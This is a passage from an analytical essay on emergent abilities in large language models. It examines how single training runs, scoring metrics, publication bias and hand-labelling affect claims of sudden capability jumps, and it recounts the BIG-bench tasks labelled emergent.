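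Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, cite Schaeffer and colleagues for the claim that 8% of the BIG-bench datasets with the most abrupt curves remain emergent. In the original count, 8% is the share of hand-labelled jumps found under metrics other than those that account for the 92%. It is not the share of jumps that still appeared after rescoring, and some of those other metrics may produce jumps too.

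### One training run per model size

A large test removes luck in answering, but training also involves luck. Training starts from random numbers and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. Because large models are expensive to train, a scaling curve usually has one run at each size.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to count and to add numbers written with their digits in reverse, using 250 random seeds at each network size for counting and 200 for addition. For addition, the training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40, so a network could succeed only if it had learned a method that extended to longer problems. At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, one of runs that mostly failed and one of runs that mostly succeeded.

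As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy both increased fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size. In the counting task, one seed produced a sharp jump across the sizes and another produced an almost straight line, with the same data and settings. The researchers picked those two seeds as the extremes out of 250, so the pair shows the range of possible curves, and a typical seed could look like neither.

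Training only one model at each size can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model family has five sizes, and the chance that a run learns some task rises steadily from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A run that learns the task scores 90%, and one that doesn't scores 5%. Over many runs, average accuracy rises by 17 points with each size, but a developer with one run per size sees only scores of 5% and 90%. There is a 57% chance that every run below some size fails and every run from that size up succeeds, which looks like a perfect jump. That jump can fall between any two neighboring sizes. There is also a 41% chance that at least one model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, in which case researchers would probably consider the task too noisy to classify.

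The jump in this example is real, in that the successful models can do the task and the others can't. But a single curve in which the ability emerges at the third size suggests that scale determines where the jump occurs, when another seed might have put it at the second or the fifth. A group that trains the family twice and reports only the cleaner curve adds selection bias to this random variation.

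Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold in network size for the addition task. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the networks had three layers, or once each layer had two attention heads (the components that determine which earlier tokens the network uses). Most runs succeeded only in considerably larger networks. People who believe in emergence would expect such a threshold, but a typical single-run curve would have overestimated it.

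The same team also tested language models, using two sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They replaced part of each model's upper layers with random numbers, trained it further on mixtures of news and exam questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, the smaller model's results split into two groups. Some versions scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, and the rest scored 25% (the chance level) or better. The larger model consistently scored around chance or above. The method is a substitute for training whole models repeatedly, which would take more compute, and the split largely reflects whether a version learned the answer format, so the results are only indirect evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

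Full training runs are available for Pythia, a family of small public language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. With only ten seeds per size, a true success rate of 74% would still produce ten successes one time in twenty. Larger models also learned the task earlier in training on average, but the timing varied between seeds.

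The results of Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a change in attention explains the all-or-nothing pattern. The probability that a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two successive checkpoints. At the same point, the attention of several heads went from evenly spread to concentrated on the few earlier tokens that mattered. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint, it recovered most of the missing performance. The main analysis used a single prompt for each task, the smallest possible test, but they report that the findings also hold with several prompts.

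These models are all far smaller than the ones in which many of the best-known jumps occur, which have 13 to 540 billion parameters. Variation between runs could be smaller or larger at that scale. Until someone repeats a large training run several times, researchers can only infer from small models how this variation affects the published thresholds.

### Jumps that remain when the metric changes

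Wei and colleagues had agreed in their survey that exact match can make a series of small improvements look like emergence. They also measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks with jumps, and it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly right. They added that the size at which the score will start to rise cannot be predicted from the improving loss.

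Schaeffer and colleagues' point about thresholds in multiple-choice scoring answers much of the objection about classification. They also point out that scores can jump abruptly under BLEU, one of the metrics for the six tasks, even though it gives partial credit for sharing runs of words with a reference answer. BLEU is based on matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect answer of three words can score zero. A jump under a metric with partial credit therefore doesn't prove that the underlying ability jumped.

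Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and plotted performance on 12 datasets against each model's loss on its training text instead of its size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then improved. The same turning point appeared on the exams when they used continuous metrics, including the probability of the correct option.

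The Brier score was a partial exception, since it also improved before the turning point. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task, as a simple example shows. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 because it is less overconfident, although it knows no more than the first. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could have come from such a drop in overconfidence, which would make the disappearance of its jumps weaker evidence that the metric caused them.

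*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the result of Du and colleagues as suggesting that sharp improvement reflects a learning threshold and is not solely an artefact of the metric. The result does seem to support a threshold, but it is weaker evidence that the improvement is sharp. Past the threshold, performance rose gradually as the loss fell. Each further drop in loss also takes more computation than the last, so the rise would look even more gradual on an ordinary scaling curve. Performance on a task can stay at chance for a long time and then improve slowly, which makes the start of the improvement hard to predict even though there is no jump.

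The two sides are closer than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they allow that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to. They also accept that the best metric depends on what people want from a model. An answer with one wrong digit is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum, so exact match measures the right thing for them, including the jump. Counting wrong digits is more useful for forecasting how the next model will perform.

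## Which scaling results get written up and accepted

Whichever metric a research team chooses, it has to decide whether to write about the resulting scaling curve. If a company owns the model, the company also has to agree to release the model, or at least its scores. For a conference or journal to publish the paper, reviewers have to accept it.

Small preferences at these steps add up. Let w be a null result's chance of being written up, divided by the same chance for a jump. Let r be the corresponding ratio for the company's decision and v the one for the reviewers' decision, each counting only results that got through the earlier steps. The ratio b/a from the first section is then

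b/a = w × r × v

If a null result is half as likely as a jump to get through each step, b/a is 1/8, as in the first section's example, where jumps made up 10% of tested tasks and 47% of published results. Even if a null result is 80% as likely as a jump to get through each step, b/a is only about a half.

### The author's decision

A smooth curve only confirms what researchers expected, and a flat one may reflect a confusing prompt, broken scoring or models that are too small. A jump raises less doubt about the prompt and the scoring, because both worked for the largest model. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) divides failed studies into those with a faulty method, those with a sound method that found nothing, and ambiguous ones where nobody can tell which happened. Most flat curves probably start out ambiguous. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues,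 2019) warns that a negative result in machine learning may be due only to a poor implementation.

The team can investigate by trying other prompts, but this may change the mix of flat curves and jumps. Researchers have more reason to try a new prompt after a flat curve than after a jump. If the fifth prompt works for the largest model and still fails for the others, the flat curve becomes a jump. The jump may be real, but if the team tried the new prompts only on its largest model, the smaller models' low scores were obtained with a worse prompt.

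Researchers can also have good reasons to leave out flat tasks. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) studied how design choices affect the scores of 92 public models. It left out two groups of mathematics tasks because few of the models scored above zero, and disclosed this in a footnote. The choice was sensible, because scores that are nearly all zero can't help explain why some models do better than others. But one of the groups was arithmetic, which produced GPT-3's best-known jump. Dropping tasks with mostly zero scores can therefore remove jumps as well as flat curves.

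The most relevant figure comes from a 2014 social science study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits. According to Lee, it found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results from experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, so at most about a third could have reached a reviewer. The share of null results that go unreported may well be smaller in scaling studies, because researchers can report a task without a jump in one row of an appendix, whereas a null result in social science may need its own paper.

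### The company's decision

Companies train most of the largest models. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that industry produced most of the significant machine learning models, and argues that unequal access to computing power determines who gets to publish.

Liu and colleagues write that people are likely to release a new model when it does well, although they don't measure how likely. Suppose a company's largest model is no better than the previous size on a range of tasks. The company can change the training recipe and train again, and outsiders may never see the curves that levelled off. This would hide flat and worsening curves more than curves that improve smoothly. Smooth curves are more likely to be left out later, when the company writes the announcement, because it has limited space and wants to show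 what sets the new model apart.

A company may also choose not to publish a jump in ability, for example if competitors could copy the method or the ability looks dangerous. The direction of the bias is therefore less certain for companies' decisions than for authors' decisions.

People who introduce something new seldom report that it performed worse than what already existed. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) examined papers on classification methods in seven journals from 2010 to 2012. Of the 43 that introduced a new method and compared it with others on real data, none concluded that the new method was worse. Of the 12 that only compared existing methods, five named no clear winner. The journals were not a random sample, and about a third of the 43 papers claimed only that the new method did about as well as its rivals.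 But a company that presents its own model is in much the same position as the inventor of a method.

Outsiders could correct the record if they could run the missing tests themselves, which can take little computing time when the models are public. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023), a study of tasks on which performance gets worse, reports needing just under 42 hours on one graphics processor, since it tested existing Pythia models and trained none. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, and the best-known jumps occur in larger models. To check those jumps, an outsider would need access to every size in a company's model family or enough money to train a similar family.

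### The reviewer's decision

Karl and colleagues argue that reviewers have come to use a method's performance as an easily measured proxy for a paper's worth. They disclose that some of their own papers were rejected for lacking competitive results. This standard doesn't favor a smooth curve on a new task, which beats no earlier result, or a flat curve, which shows models failing. Reviewers can also reasonably ask whether another prompt would have changed a flat result, and no paper can test every prompt.

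Reviewers have little time to check scaling results. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track*, say that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received over 27,000 submissions that year and that reviewers get only several weeks. A reviewer can see a jump in performance at a glance, but must check the prompts and the scoring before a flat curve is convincing.

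Rejection probably matters less in research on emergent abilities than in psychology, because authors can put a paper on a preprint server without a reviewer's approval. Reviewers can still influence which results authors submit. Gencoglu and colleagues point out that authors' reluctance to report negative results is hard to separate from journals' preferences, since authors may be responding to what editors want. Even a complete record of accepted and rejected papers would miss the ones that authors didn't submit because they expected a rejection.

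### No count of the missing tasks

Nobody appears to have measured how often results on tasks without jumps go unpublished. The reasons given so far make it plausible that such results are underreported, but they don't give a value for b/a.

The closest attempt to address publication bias in scaling research is a check that Liu and colleagues ran on their own results. They distinguish two kinds of bias. The first arises because some model designs may never be trained or reported. They call these designs "inherently unobservable" and don't try to correct for them. The second affects available results, because noisy estimates are more likely to look large and so attract attention. To correct for it, they related each design feature's apparent benefit on each task to the uncertainty of the estimate, then worked out the benefit a perfectly precise estimate would show. The corrected benefits were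 small, at most about 0.034 in accuracy. The check supports their conclusions about model design, but it can't reveal a task that somebody tested and left out.

A more ambitious correction comes from medicine. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, studied programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Published accuracy tended to be lower in studies with more patients, although more data should help. Their explanation is that small studies give erratic results and that mainly the lucky ones get published. In their model, a study with n patients finds an accuracy of

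y = A + αn^β + noise

where A is the accuracy that unlimited data would allow. Both α and β are negative, so accuracy climbs towards A as n grows. The noise shrinks with n, and its average is above zero because researchers tune their programs to the test data. A team publishes only if y exceeds some threshold. From the published values alone, the method estimates the curve that all the studies, published or not, would have shown.

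Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of A with later, larger studies of three disorders. The later results fell within the estimated ranges for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but not for autism, where the range was 80% to 93% and a study of 1,026 people reported 75%.

This approach would be difficult to apply to emergent abilities. Saidi and colleagues could assume that many teams were measuring roughly the same quantity and that high values were more likely to be published. Scaling studies measure a different ability on each task, and publication is suspected to depend on the shape of the curve instead of its height. A published jump on one task gives no evidence about whether a smooth curve on another went unpublished. Part of the idea might still be useful. If luck produces many of the published jumps, they should be more common on tests with few questions, which could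 be checked from published papers. This would help to find false jumps but not missing null results.

### Machine learning for fluid equations

There is more detailed evidence of biased reporting in a neighbouring field. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids. Standard numerical methods already solve these equations, so the main attraction of machine learning is speed.

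One estimate of how often the field reports positive results uses the 400 articles that cited one well-known paper. Of these, 232 had abstracts that reported positive or negative experimental results. Only positive results appeared in 220 abstracts, both kinds appeared in 12, and none had only negative results. If the 232 were a random sample, the true share of purely negative abstracts would very likely be below 1.3%. However, the cited paper claims a large gain in speed, and researchers who cite it may be unusually interested in promoting such methods. Authors also tend to put their best results in the abstract, so some articles may report failures in the main text.

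In a separate systematic review, McGreivy and Hakim searched, with some exclusions, for every article that compared the speed of a machine learning solver with that of a standard method. Of the 82 they found, the machine learning solver was faster in 76, slower in four, and had similar or mixed results in two. But 60 of those 76 articles used a weak baseline, meaning a standard method that was inefficient or was slowed down by being run at needlessly high accuracy. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method was faster in seven. In one case, a solver supposedly 1,000 times faster turned out to be ten times slower. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

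McGreivy and Hakim's third comparison was meant to show selective reporting directly. They collected 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks, a type of solver that specialists know to be slow, and that also ran a standard method to check accuracy. The articles' authors must therefore have noticed the difference in speed, but only five of the articles mentioned it in the abstract. By comparison, 61 of the 76 articles in which machine learning outperformed a standard method mentioned that result in the abstract.

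The contrast between 8% and 80% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 76 articles were in the review only if they compared speeds somewhere in the text, while the 60 did not have to meet this condition. Only seven of the 60 compared speeds at all. If those seven include the five with a comparison in the abstract, then 71% of the articles that made a comparison put it in the abstract, close to the 80% for the winners. It is more informative that 53 of the 60 left out an unflattering comparison they could easily have made, though nobody knows how many authors with a fast solver would have left it out too.

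McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias, but not proof. Lee summarizes their work more confidently, writing that they concluded negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish them.

The finding about baselines applies fairly well to scaling studies, because the smaller models on a scaling curve are the baseline for the largest one. If the test has too few questions to detect the smaller models' occasional successes, or if those models get a worse prompt, the largest model's advantage will look more sudden than it is.

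The finding about positive results applies less well here, because "positive" in this field means that the new method outperformed existing ones. By that standard a smooth scaling curve is also positive, since the larger model did better than the smaller one. A preference for positive results would hide tasks on which performance stayed flat or got worse, which would make jumps look more common, but it would not favour jumps over smooth curves. That would require a preference for surprising results, which McGreivy and Hakim did not study.

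### Positive results in other sciences

In *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli (2010) sampled papers from journals in 20 disciplines and recorded whether each one supported the hypothesis it tested. The share that did ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. The table compares his overall figure with the results from computing.

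| Source | Sample | What counts as positive | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanelli | 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis | Full or partial support for it | 84% |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 232 abstracts | Only positive results | 95% |
| McGreivy and Hakim | 82 articles that compared speeds | Machine learning was faster or cheaper | 93% |
| Boulesteix and colleagues | 43 papers with a new classification method | The new method did at least about as well as its rivals | 100% |

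The shares are not directly comparable, because each study defined a positive result differently. Under Fanelli's rule, the 12 abstracts with mixed results would probably count as positive, which would raise the 95% to 100%. A high share also doesn't prove bias, since researchers can choose to test hypotheses that are likely to be true.

Fanelli estimated that the odds of a positive result in computer science were about twice those in space science, with a margin of error that just includes no difference. The odds were higher in most other disciplines, so computer science doesn't stand out as especially biased in his figures. But he sampled journals, and machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. His method would also have excluded the many papers with scaling curves that don't test a stated hypothesis.

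*A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* reports that a later study by Fanelli found the share of positive papers rising from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007, while the absolute number of negative papers did not decline. Similarly, papers reporting jumps could make up a growing share of the literature on language models because researchers publish more of them, even if they hide no more null results than before.

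### Do critiques restore the balance?

Researchers can also gain recognition by showing that a celebrated result is wrong. The "mirage" paper, which attributed many jumps in performance to the choice of metric, was prominent at NeurIPS 2023. Its argument has since appeared in general accounts of the field. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, presents it immediately after defining emergent abilities.

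Another critique, *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, appeared at ACL 2024, a major conference on language processing. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments and concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and in-context learning (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt). This conclusion is about what causes the abilities, so performance could still jump on some tasks if in-context learning itself improved abruptly with scale.

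It is unclear how easily such critiques get published. Karl and colleagues say that papers on the failings of well-known methods arguably appear more often than papers on new methods that failed, but they give no count. Schaeffer and colleagues, three of whom wrote the "mirage" paper, complain in their 2025 position paper that machine learning conferences have no official route for critiques. They mention a researcher who found that the competing method in a published comparison was badly tuned, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal, and their own success at NeurIPS shows that a critique can be accepted through the ordinary route.

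Even many critiques would not add the missing null results to the literature, because critics mostly start from jumps that are already famous. In the first section's example, 1,000 tested tasks included 100 jumps, and the published results were 80 jumps and 90 null results. Suppose critics show that half of all jumps, published or not, come from the choice of metric. The published share of jumps then falls from 47% to about 24%, but the true share also falls, from 10% to 5%. The published share is still 4.7 times the true share, because the critics relabelled published tasks but added no unpublished ones.

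Critiques may also introduce bias. A critic who rescores a well-known jump can publish more easily if it disappears than if it survives, because survival confirms what people already believed. If only the disappearances are published, readers will overestimate how many jumps are artefacts. The controversy probably limits this effect, since evidence that a jump survives becomes worth publishing once a prominent paper has called such jumps a mirage. The work by Du and colleagues on thresholds in the training loss is an example of such evidence.

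The Inverse Scaling Prize brought in new tasks by offering money for ones on which larger models do worse. Its organizers released the tasks, and *Emergent inabilities?* used them. The prize made one kind of null result more attractive to find and report. But entrants looked specifically for declines, so their successes show that declines exist, not how common they are. The prize also gave nobody a reason to submit a smooth or flat curve. If its tasks were added to the published record, a count of the curves would probably include too many declines and still too few smooth and flat curves.

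## How many BIG-bench tasks showed a jump, and how the count was repeated

The 2022 survey by Wei and colleagues, which popularized the term "emergent abilities", has an appendix that sorts all 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their scaling curves. It includes tasks where performance improved smoothly, stayed flat or got worse, as well as those where it jumped. For this count, b/a is therefore 1, and the share of jumps needs no correction for unpublished results.

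### Counting the lists

The appendix names the tasks in each group but doesn't add them up. Counting the names gives these totals.

| Group | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 58 | Date understanding, unit conversion |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | Word unscrambling, logical deduction |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | English proverbs, logic grid puzzles |
| Flat | 45 | Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move |
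| Other | 40 | Movie recommendation, spelling bee |

The last group contains 27 tasks on which models beat chance but their scores have no clear relation to scale, five on which performance gets worse with scale, three with too few questions, three with incomplete results, and two that fit nowhere else.

Jumps therefore make up 67 of the 210 tasks, or 32%. The share changes a good deal with the choice of denominator.

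| Jumps counted | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 67 | All 210 tasks | 32% |
| All 67 | The 170 smooth, emergent and flat tasks | 39% |
| All 67 | The 125 tasks that improved with scale | 54% |
| 25, without PaLM's | All 210 tasks | 12% |
| 25, without PaLM's | The 83 tasks that were smooth or had already jumped | 30% |

The right denominator depends on the question. About a third of all BIG-bench tasks showed a jump. For someone who already knows that models improved on a task and wants to know whether the improvement was sudden, the relevant figure is 54%. For an evaluator who wants to know whether the next model will succeed at something all current models fail at, the relevant tasks are the 87 on which GPT-3 and LaMDA had stayed near chance. PaLM did better than chance on 42 of them, or 48%.

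The bottom two rows show how much the result depends on which models had been built. If the survey had stopped before PaLM, the share of tasks showing a jump would have been 12% instead of 32%, assuming the smooth tasks would still have looked smooth without PaLM. All these shares are for BIG-bench, whose organizers had asked for tasks beyond the abilities of existing models.

Wei and colleagues also compared tasks by the keywords that contributors had attached to them, such as "common sense" or "multilingual". A relatively low percentage of arithmetic and mathematics tasks showed a jump, which surprised the researchers because some of the earliest examples of emergence were arithmetic. The percentages were highest for analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding.

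That ranking is unreliable because a keyword needed only five tasks to be included. Even if the underlying rate of jumps were 39% for every keyword, a keyword with five tasks would have about a 30% chance of showing three or more jumps. Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend in the types of task that jump. They also noticed that ranking keywords by the number of jumps instead of the percentage mostly picks out the most common keywords.

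### Labels made by eye

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand and acknowledged that judging performance "near-random" is subjective. Two of them worked together and agreed with confidence on every task they labelled emergent. They don't report how often they disagreed at first, or how two people working separately would have labelled the same curves.

The judges had to be confident only when they labeled a task emergent, so they probably put doubtful cases in the other groups, which would make 67 an underestimate. But both judges were writing a paper about emergence and knew what they were looking for, which may have raised the count. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

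In the hyperbaton task, a model picks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the right order, and in navigate it decides whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, so guessing earns 50% on both. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that the largest PaLM model scored 54.2% on hyperbaton and 55.3% on navigate. Yet Wei and colleagues list hyperbaton as emergent with that model and navigate as flat. They may have looked at scores from a different prompt, so this doesn't prove they made a mistake, but it suggests that they could have put some tasks near the boundary in either category.

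Some of the 67 tasks also have small test sets. The logical arguments task has only 32 questions, which Wei and colleagues mention as a possible source of noise, but they still count it as emergent. Du and colleagues left figure-of-speech detection, another of the 67, out of their experiments because its test set was too small and its scores varied too much. A few false jumps would be unsurprising among 210 tasks, as the earlier calculation for tests of 32 questions showed, though nobody has worked out how many there are.

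In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested OPT, Meta's family of public models, on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. They identified 12 tasks with a linear pattern and six with a "breakthrough" pattern, which they describe as similar to emergence. As a rough check, the table compares their labels with those in the survey's appendix.

| Label for OPT | Tasks | Same label in the survey | Opposite label | Flat or other |
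|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Breakthrough | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The labels match for ten of the 18 tasks and differ for eight. Figure-of-speech detection, for instance, is linear for OPT but emergent in the survey, while implicatures, a test of what a speaker means but does not say, is emergent for OPT but linear in the survey. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models, since a task can jump in one model family and improve smoothly in another. But the 18 tasks were supposed to be clear examples. If changing the models and judges changes the labels of nearly half of them, a label that doesn't name the models has limited meaning. The 18 tasks were also selected for study, so six breakthroughs out of 74 is not a base rate.

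TruthfulQA illustrates emergence in the survey's main figure but has a different label in the appendix. The figure uses results from the Gopher family, in which only the largest model beat chance. The appendix covers BIG-bench's own version of the test, refers to GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, and lists that version among the tasks on which models beat chance but their performance was unrelated to scale. Both labels can be right, because the models differ and the set-up of the test probably does too.

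The arithmetic panel in the main figure shows "modified arithmetic", which the appendix lists as emergent, so it isn't a second case. It looks like one because BIG-bench also has a task called simply "arithmetic", which Wei and colleagues put under "other" with the comment that it emerges at 1 billion parameters. They seem to have left that task out of the group for GPT-3 and LaMDA because the group was meant for tasks that stay near chance until those families' largest models. Counting it as a jump would raise the total to 68. Arithmetic tasks appear in every group, since five versions of "simple arithmetic" are smooth and "multistep arithmetic" is flat.

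### Jumps that depend on a single model

Wei, the survey's lead author, later listed the 67 tasks in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* and gave the model with which each first emerged.

| Model | Place in its family | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | Second largest of eight | 2 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Largest | 15 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | Largest | 8 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | Smallest of three | 3 |
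| PaLM, 62 billion | Middle | 14 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Largest | 25 |

For 48 of the 67 tasks, the jump appears only in the largest model in its family. Within that family, the jump is a single score above chance from one training run, with no larger model to show what happens next. One would expect this if BIG-bench contains many tasks at the edge of what models could then do. It also means that most of the labels give little information about how steep the rise is. PaLM's largest model, for example, used almost nine times as much training compute as its next largest.

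The three tasks credited to PaLM's smallest model are the weakest cases. No smaller PaLM model failed at them, so the flat stretch before the jump has to come from GPT-3 and LaMDA. But the largest GPT-3 model had over 20 times as many parameters as this PaLM model and used about eight times as much training compute. A smaller model therefore succeeded where a larger one had failed, which suggests that the jump reflects a difference between model families rather than scale.

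On the 14 tasks credited to PaLM with 62 billion parameters, the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did no better than chance, so scale alone cannot explain PaLM's success. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and a better way of splitting numbers into digits as possible reasons. Performance did change with size within the PaLM family, where the 8-billion-parameter model failed and the two larger ones succeeded. Whether three results are enough to call this a jump is a matter of judgment.

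Removing only the three weakest cases leaves 64 jumps, or 30% of the 210 tasks. Removing all 17 leaves 50, or 24%. This changes the percentage less than the choice of denominator does, and 24% of all tasks is still a lot.

### Two formulas from the BIG-bench team

The BIG-bench team had proposed a less subjective method. Their "breakthroughness" is the formula introduced earlier as the emergence score, which divides the total range of a task's scores by a typical step between successive models. They paired it with a measure of "linearity", which Xia and colleagues give as

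linearity = s × (highest y − lowest y) / √(mean of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The only difference is that linearity uses the mean of the squared steps and breakthroughness uses their median. One very large step greatly increases the mean but may not change the median, so a jump has low linearity and high breakthroughness. For eight models, linearity reaches its maximum of 7 when all the steps are equal. The formulas give the following results for the GPT-3 scores in the first section.

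| Task | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Reversed words | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Three-digit addition | 2.9 | 321 |

The formulas clearly separate addition from TriviaQA but do less well on the reversed-words task, which is nearly flat. Both formulas divide by the size of the steps, so tiny improvements count as much as large ones, and a nearly flat task can look fairly smooth. Xia and colleagues found the two measures insufficient for identifying the patterns and also checked the curves by hand, which brings back some of the subjectivity the formulas were meant to remove.

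The formulas also need more than three models. Three models give only two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so breakthroughness equals linearity. Two equal steps score 2, while a flat step followed by a jump scores 1.4. PaLM has three sizes, so on PaLM's scores alone, a steady improvement would score higher on breakthroughness than a sudden one. The 42 tasks labelled emergent with PaLM therefore can't be checked this way.

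A fixed rule also needs a cut-off. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), the "mirage" paper counted a curve as possibly emergent only if its score exceeded 100. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, which looks like a jump but has a score of only 8.5. The example is fair, but 8.5 is also below their own lower cut-off of 20. It is high for four models, since equal steps would give 3, so a sensible cut-off would have to vary with the number of models.

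Berti and colleagues also report that the BIG-bench team found high breakthroughness for modified arithmetic, figure-of-speech detection and periodic elements. Wei and colleagues label the first two emergent but periodic elements smooth. Their list of smooth tasks is alphabetical except for the last four entries, which include periodic elements, so the judges may have changed their minds and moved it there.

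Xia and colleagues filled the gap between models in another way, by testing OPT models repeatedly during training. On the tasks with breakthroughs, the finished models improved suddenly with size, but accuracy rose gradually over the course of training, with large fluctuations. This suggests that some of the abruptness comes from having few finished models to compare. They acknowledge that this doesn't make the next model's score easy to predict.

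An average score doesn't show how many tasks jumped. Google compared PaLM with two earlier model families on 58 BIG-bench tasks (not the same 58 as the smooth ones) in its announcement of the model, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. The average score rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of scale. Many tasks could still have jumped, because a rise from 25% to 75% on one task adds less than one point to an average over 58. If 18 tasks jumped by that much, nine at each of PaLM's two increases in size, they would add about eight points each time, and the average would appear to rise steadily.

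### Flat tasks that later improved

GPT-3 failed on the Word in Context benchmark, and the GPT-3 team suggested that the reason might be the model's design, which processes text in one direction only. They proposed training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM, a larger model, later succeeded with the one-directional design, which shows the risk of explaining flat results too quickly.

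A model's score can rise after a flat stretch without the model getting larger. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, researchers gave the largest PaLM model a little more training with a different objective, and its score on the navigate task rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. They tested 21 BIG-bench tasks, which they had chosen because PaLM's two smaller models did badly and the largest suddenly improved, or because even the largest was near chance. They called the collection an "emergent suite". The choice suited their purpose, but selecting tasks this way determines in advance what share of them show jumps.

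The most striking change is on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which Wei and colleagues listed as flat in 2022. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, which the solver must then apply to a new grid. The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1, and by July 2026 ARC Prize had verified scores of about 98% for leading models.

These scores show that the flat label no longer holds, but not that performance on the task jumps with model size. ARC Prize attributes the big gains to reasoning at length rather than to size. The scaling curve for the kind of model Wei and colleagues studied may therefore still be flat, while a curve for reasoning models of different sizes could be smooth or abrupt.

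Flat tasks were most common in areas where text-only models had an obvious handicap. Eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks were flat, as was a high share of the tasks that involve long texts, computer code or several steps. Many later gains in these areas could come from new kinds of model and new tools, which would make them weak evidence about jumps with scale.

If larger models of the same kind had succeeded on all 45 flat tasks, the share of jumps among the 170 tasks with clear curves would be between 39%, if every flat task had improved smoothly, and 66%, if every one had jumped. The other labels are provisional too, since results from a model of intermediate size could change a task's label from a jump to a gradual rise.

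### From 67 tasks to 137 abilities

All eight panels of the survey's main figure show jumps, so the main text gives a very different picture from the appendix. The text does refer readers to the appendix for both the flat tasks and further emergent ones, so the selection is not hidden from readers who check. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022), a post on Google's research blog, presented the subject to a wider audience with three examples of jumps.

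Wei opens the list of 137 abilities by asking whether emergence is rare or whether many tasks are emergent. Wei answers that there are more than 100 examples, but doesn't say how many tasks researchers had tested. The right-hand column below comes from the survey.

| Part of the list | Entries | Number tested |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench tasks | 67 | 210 |
| MMLU subjects | 51 | 57 |
| Tasks from individual papers | 7 | Unknown |
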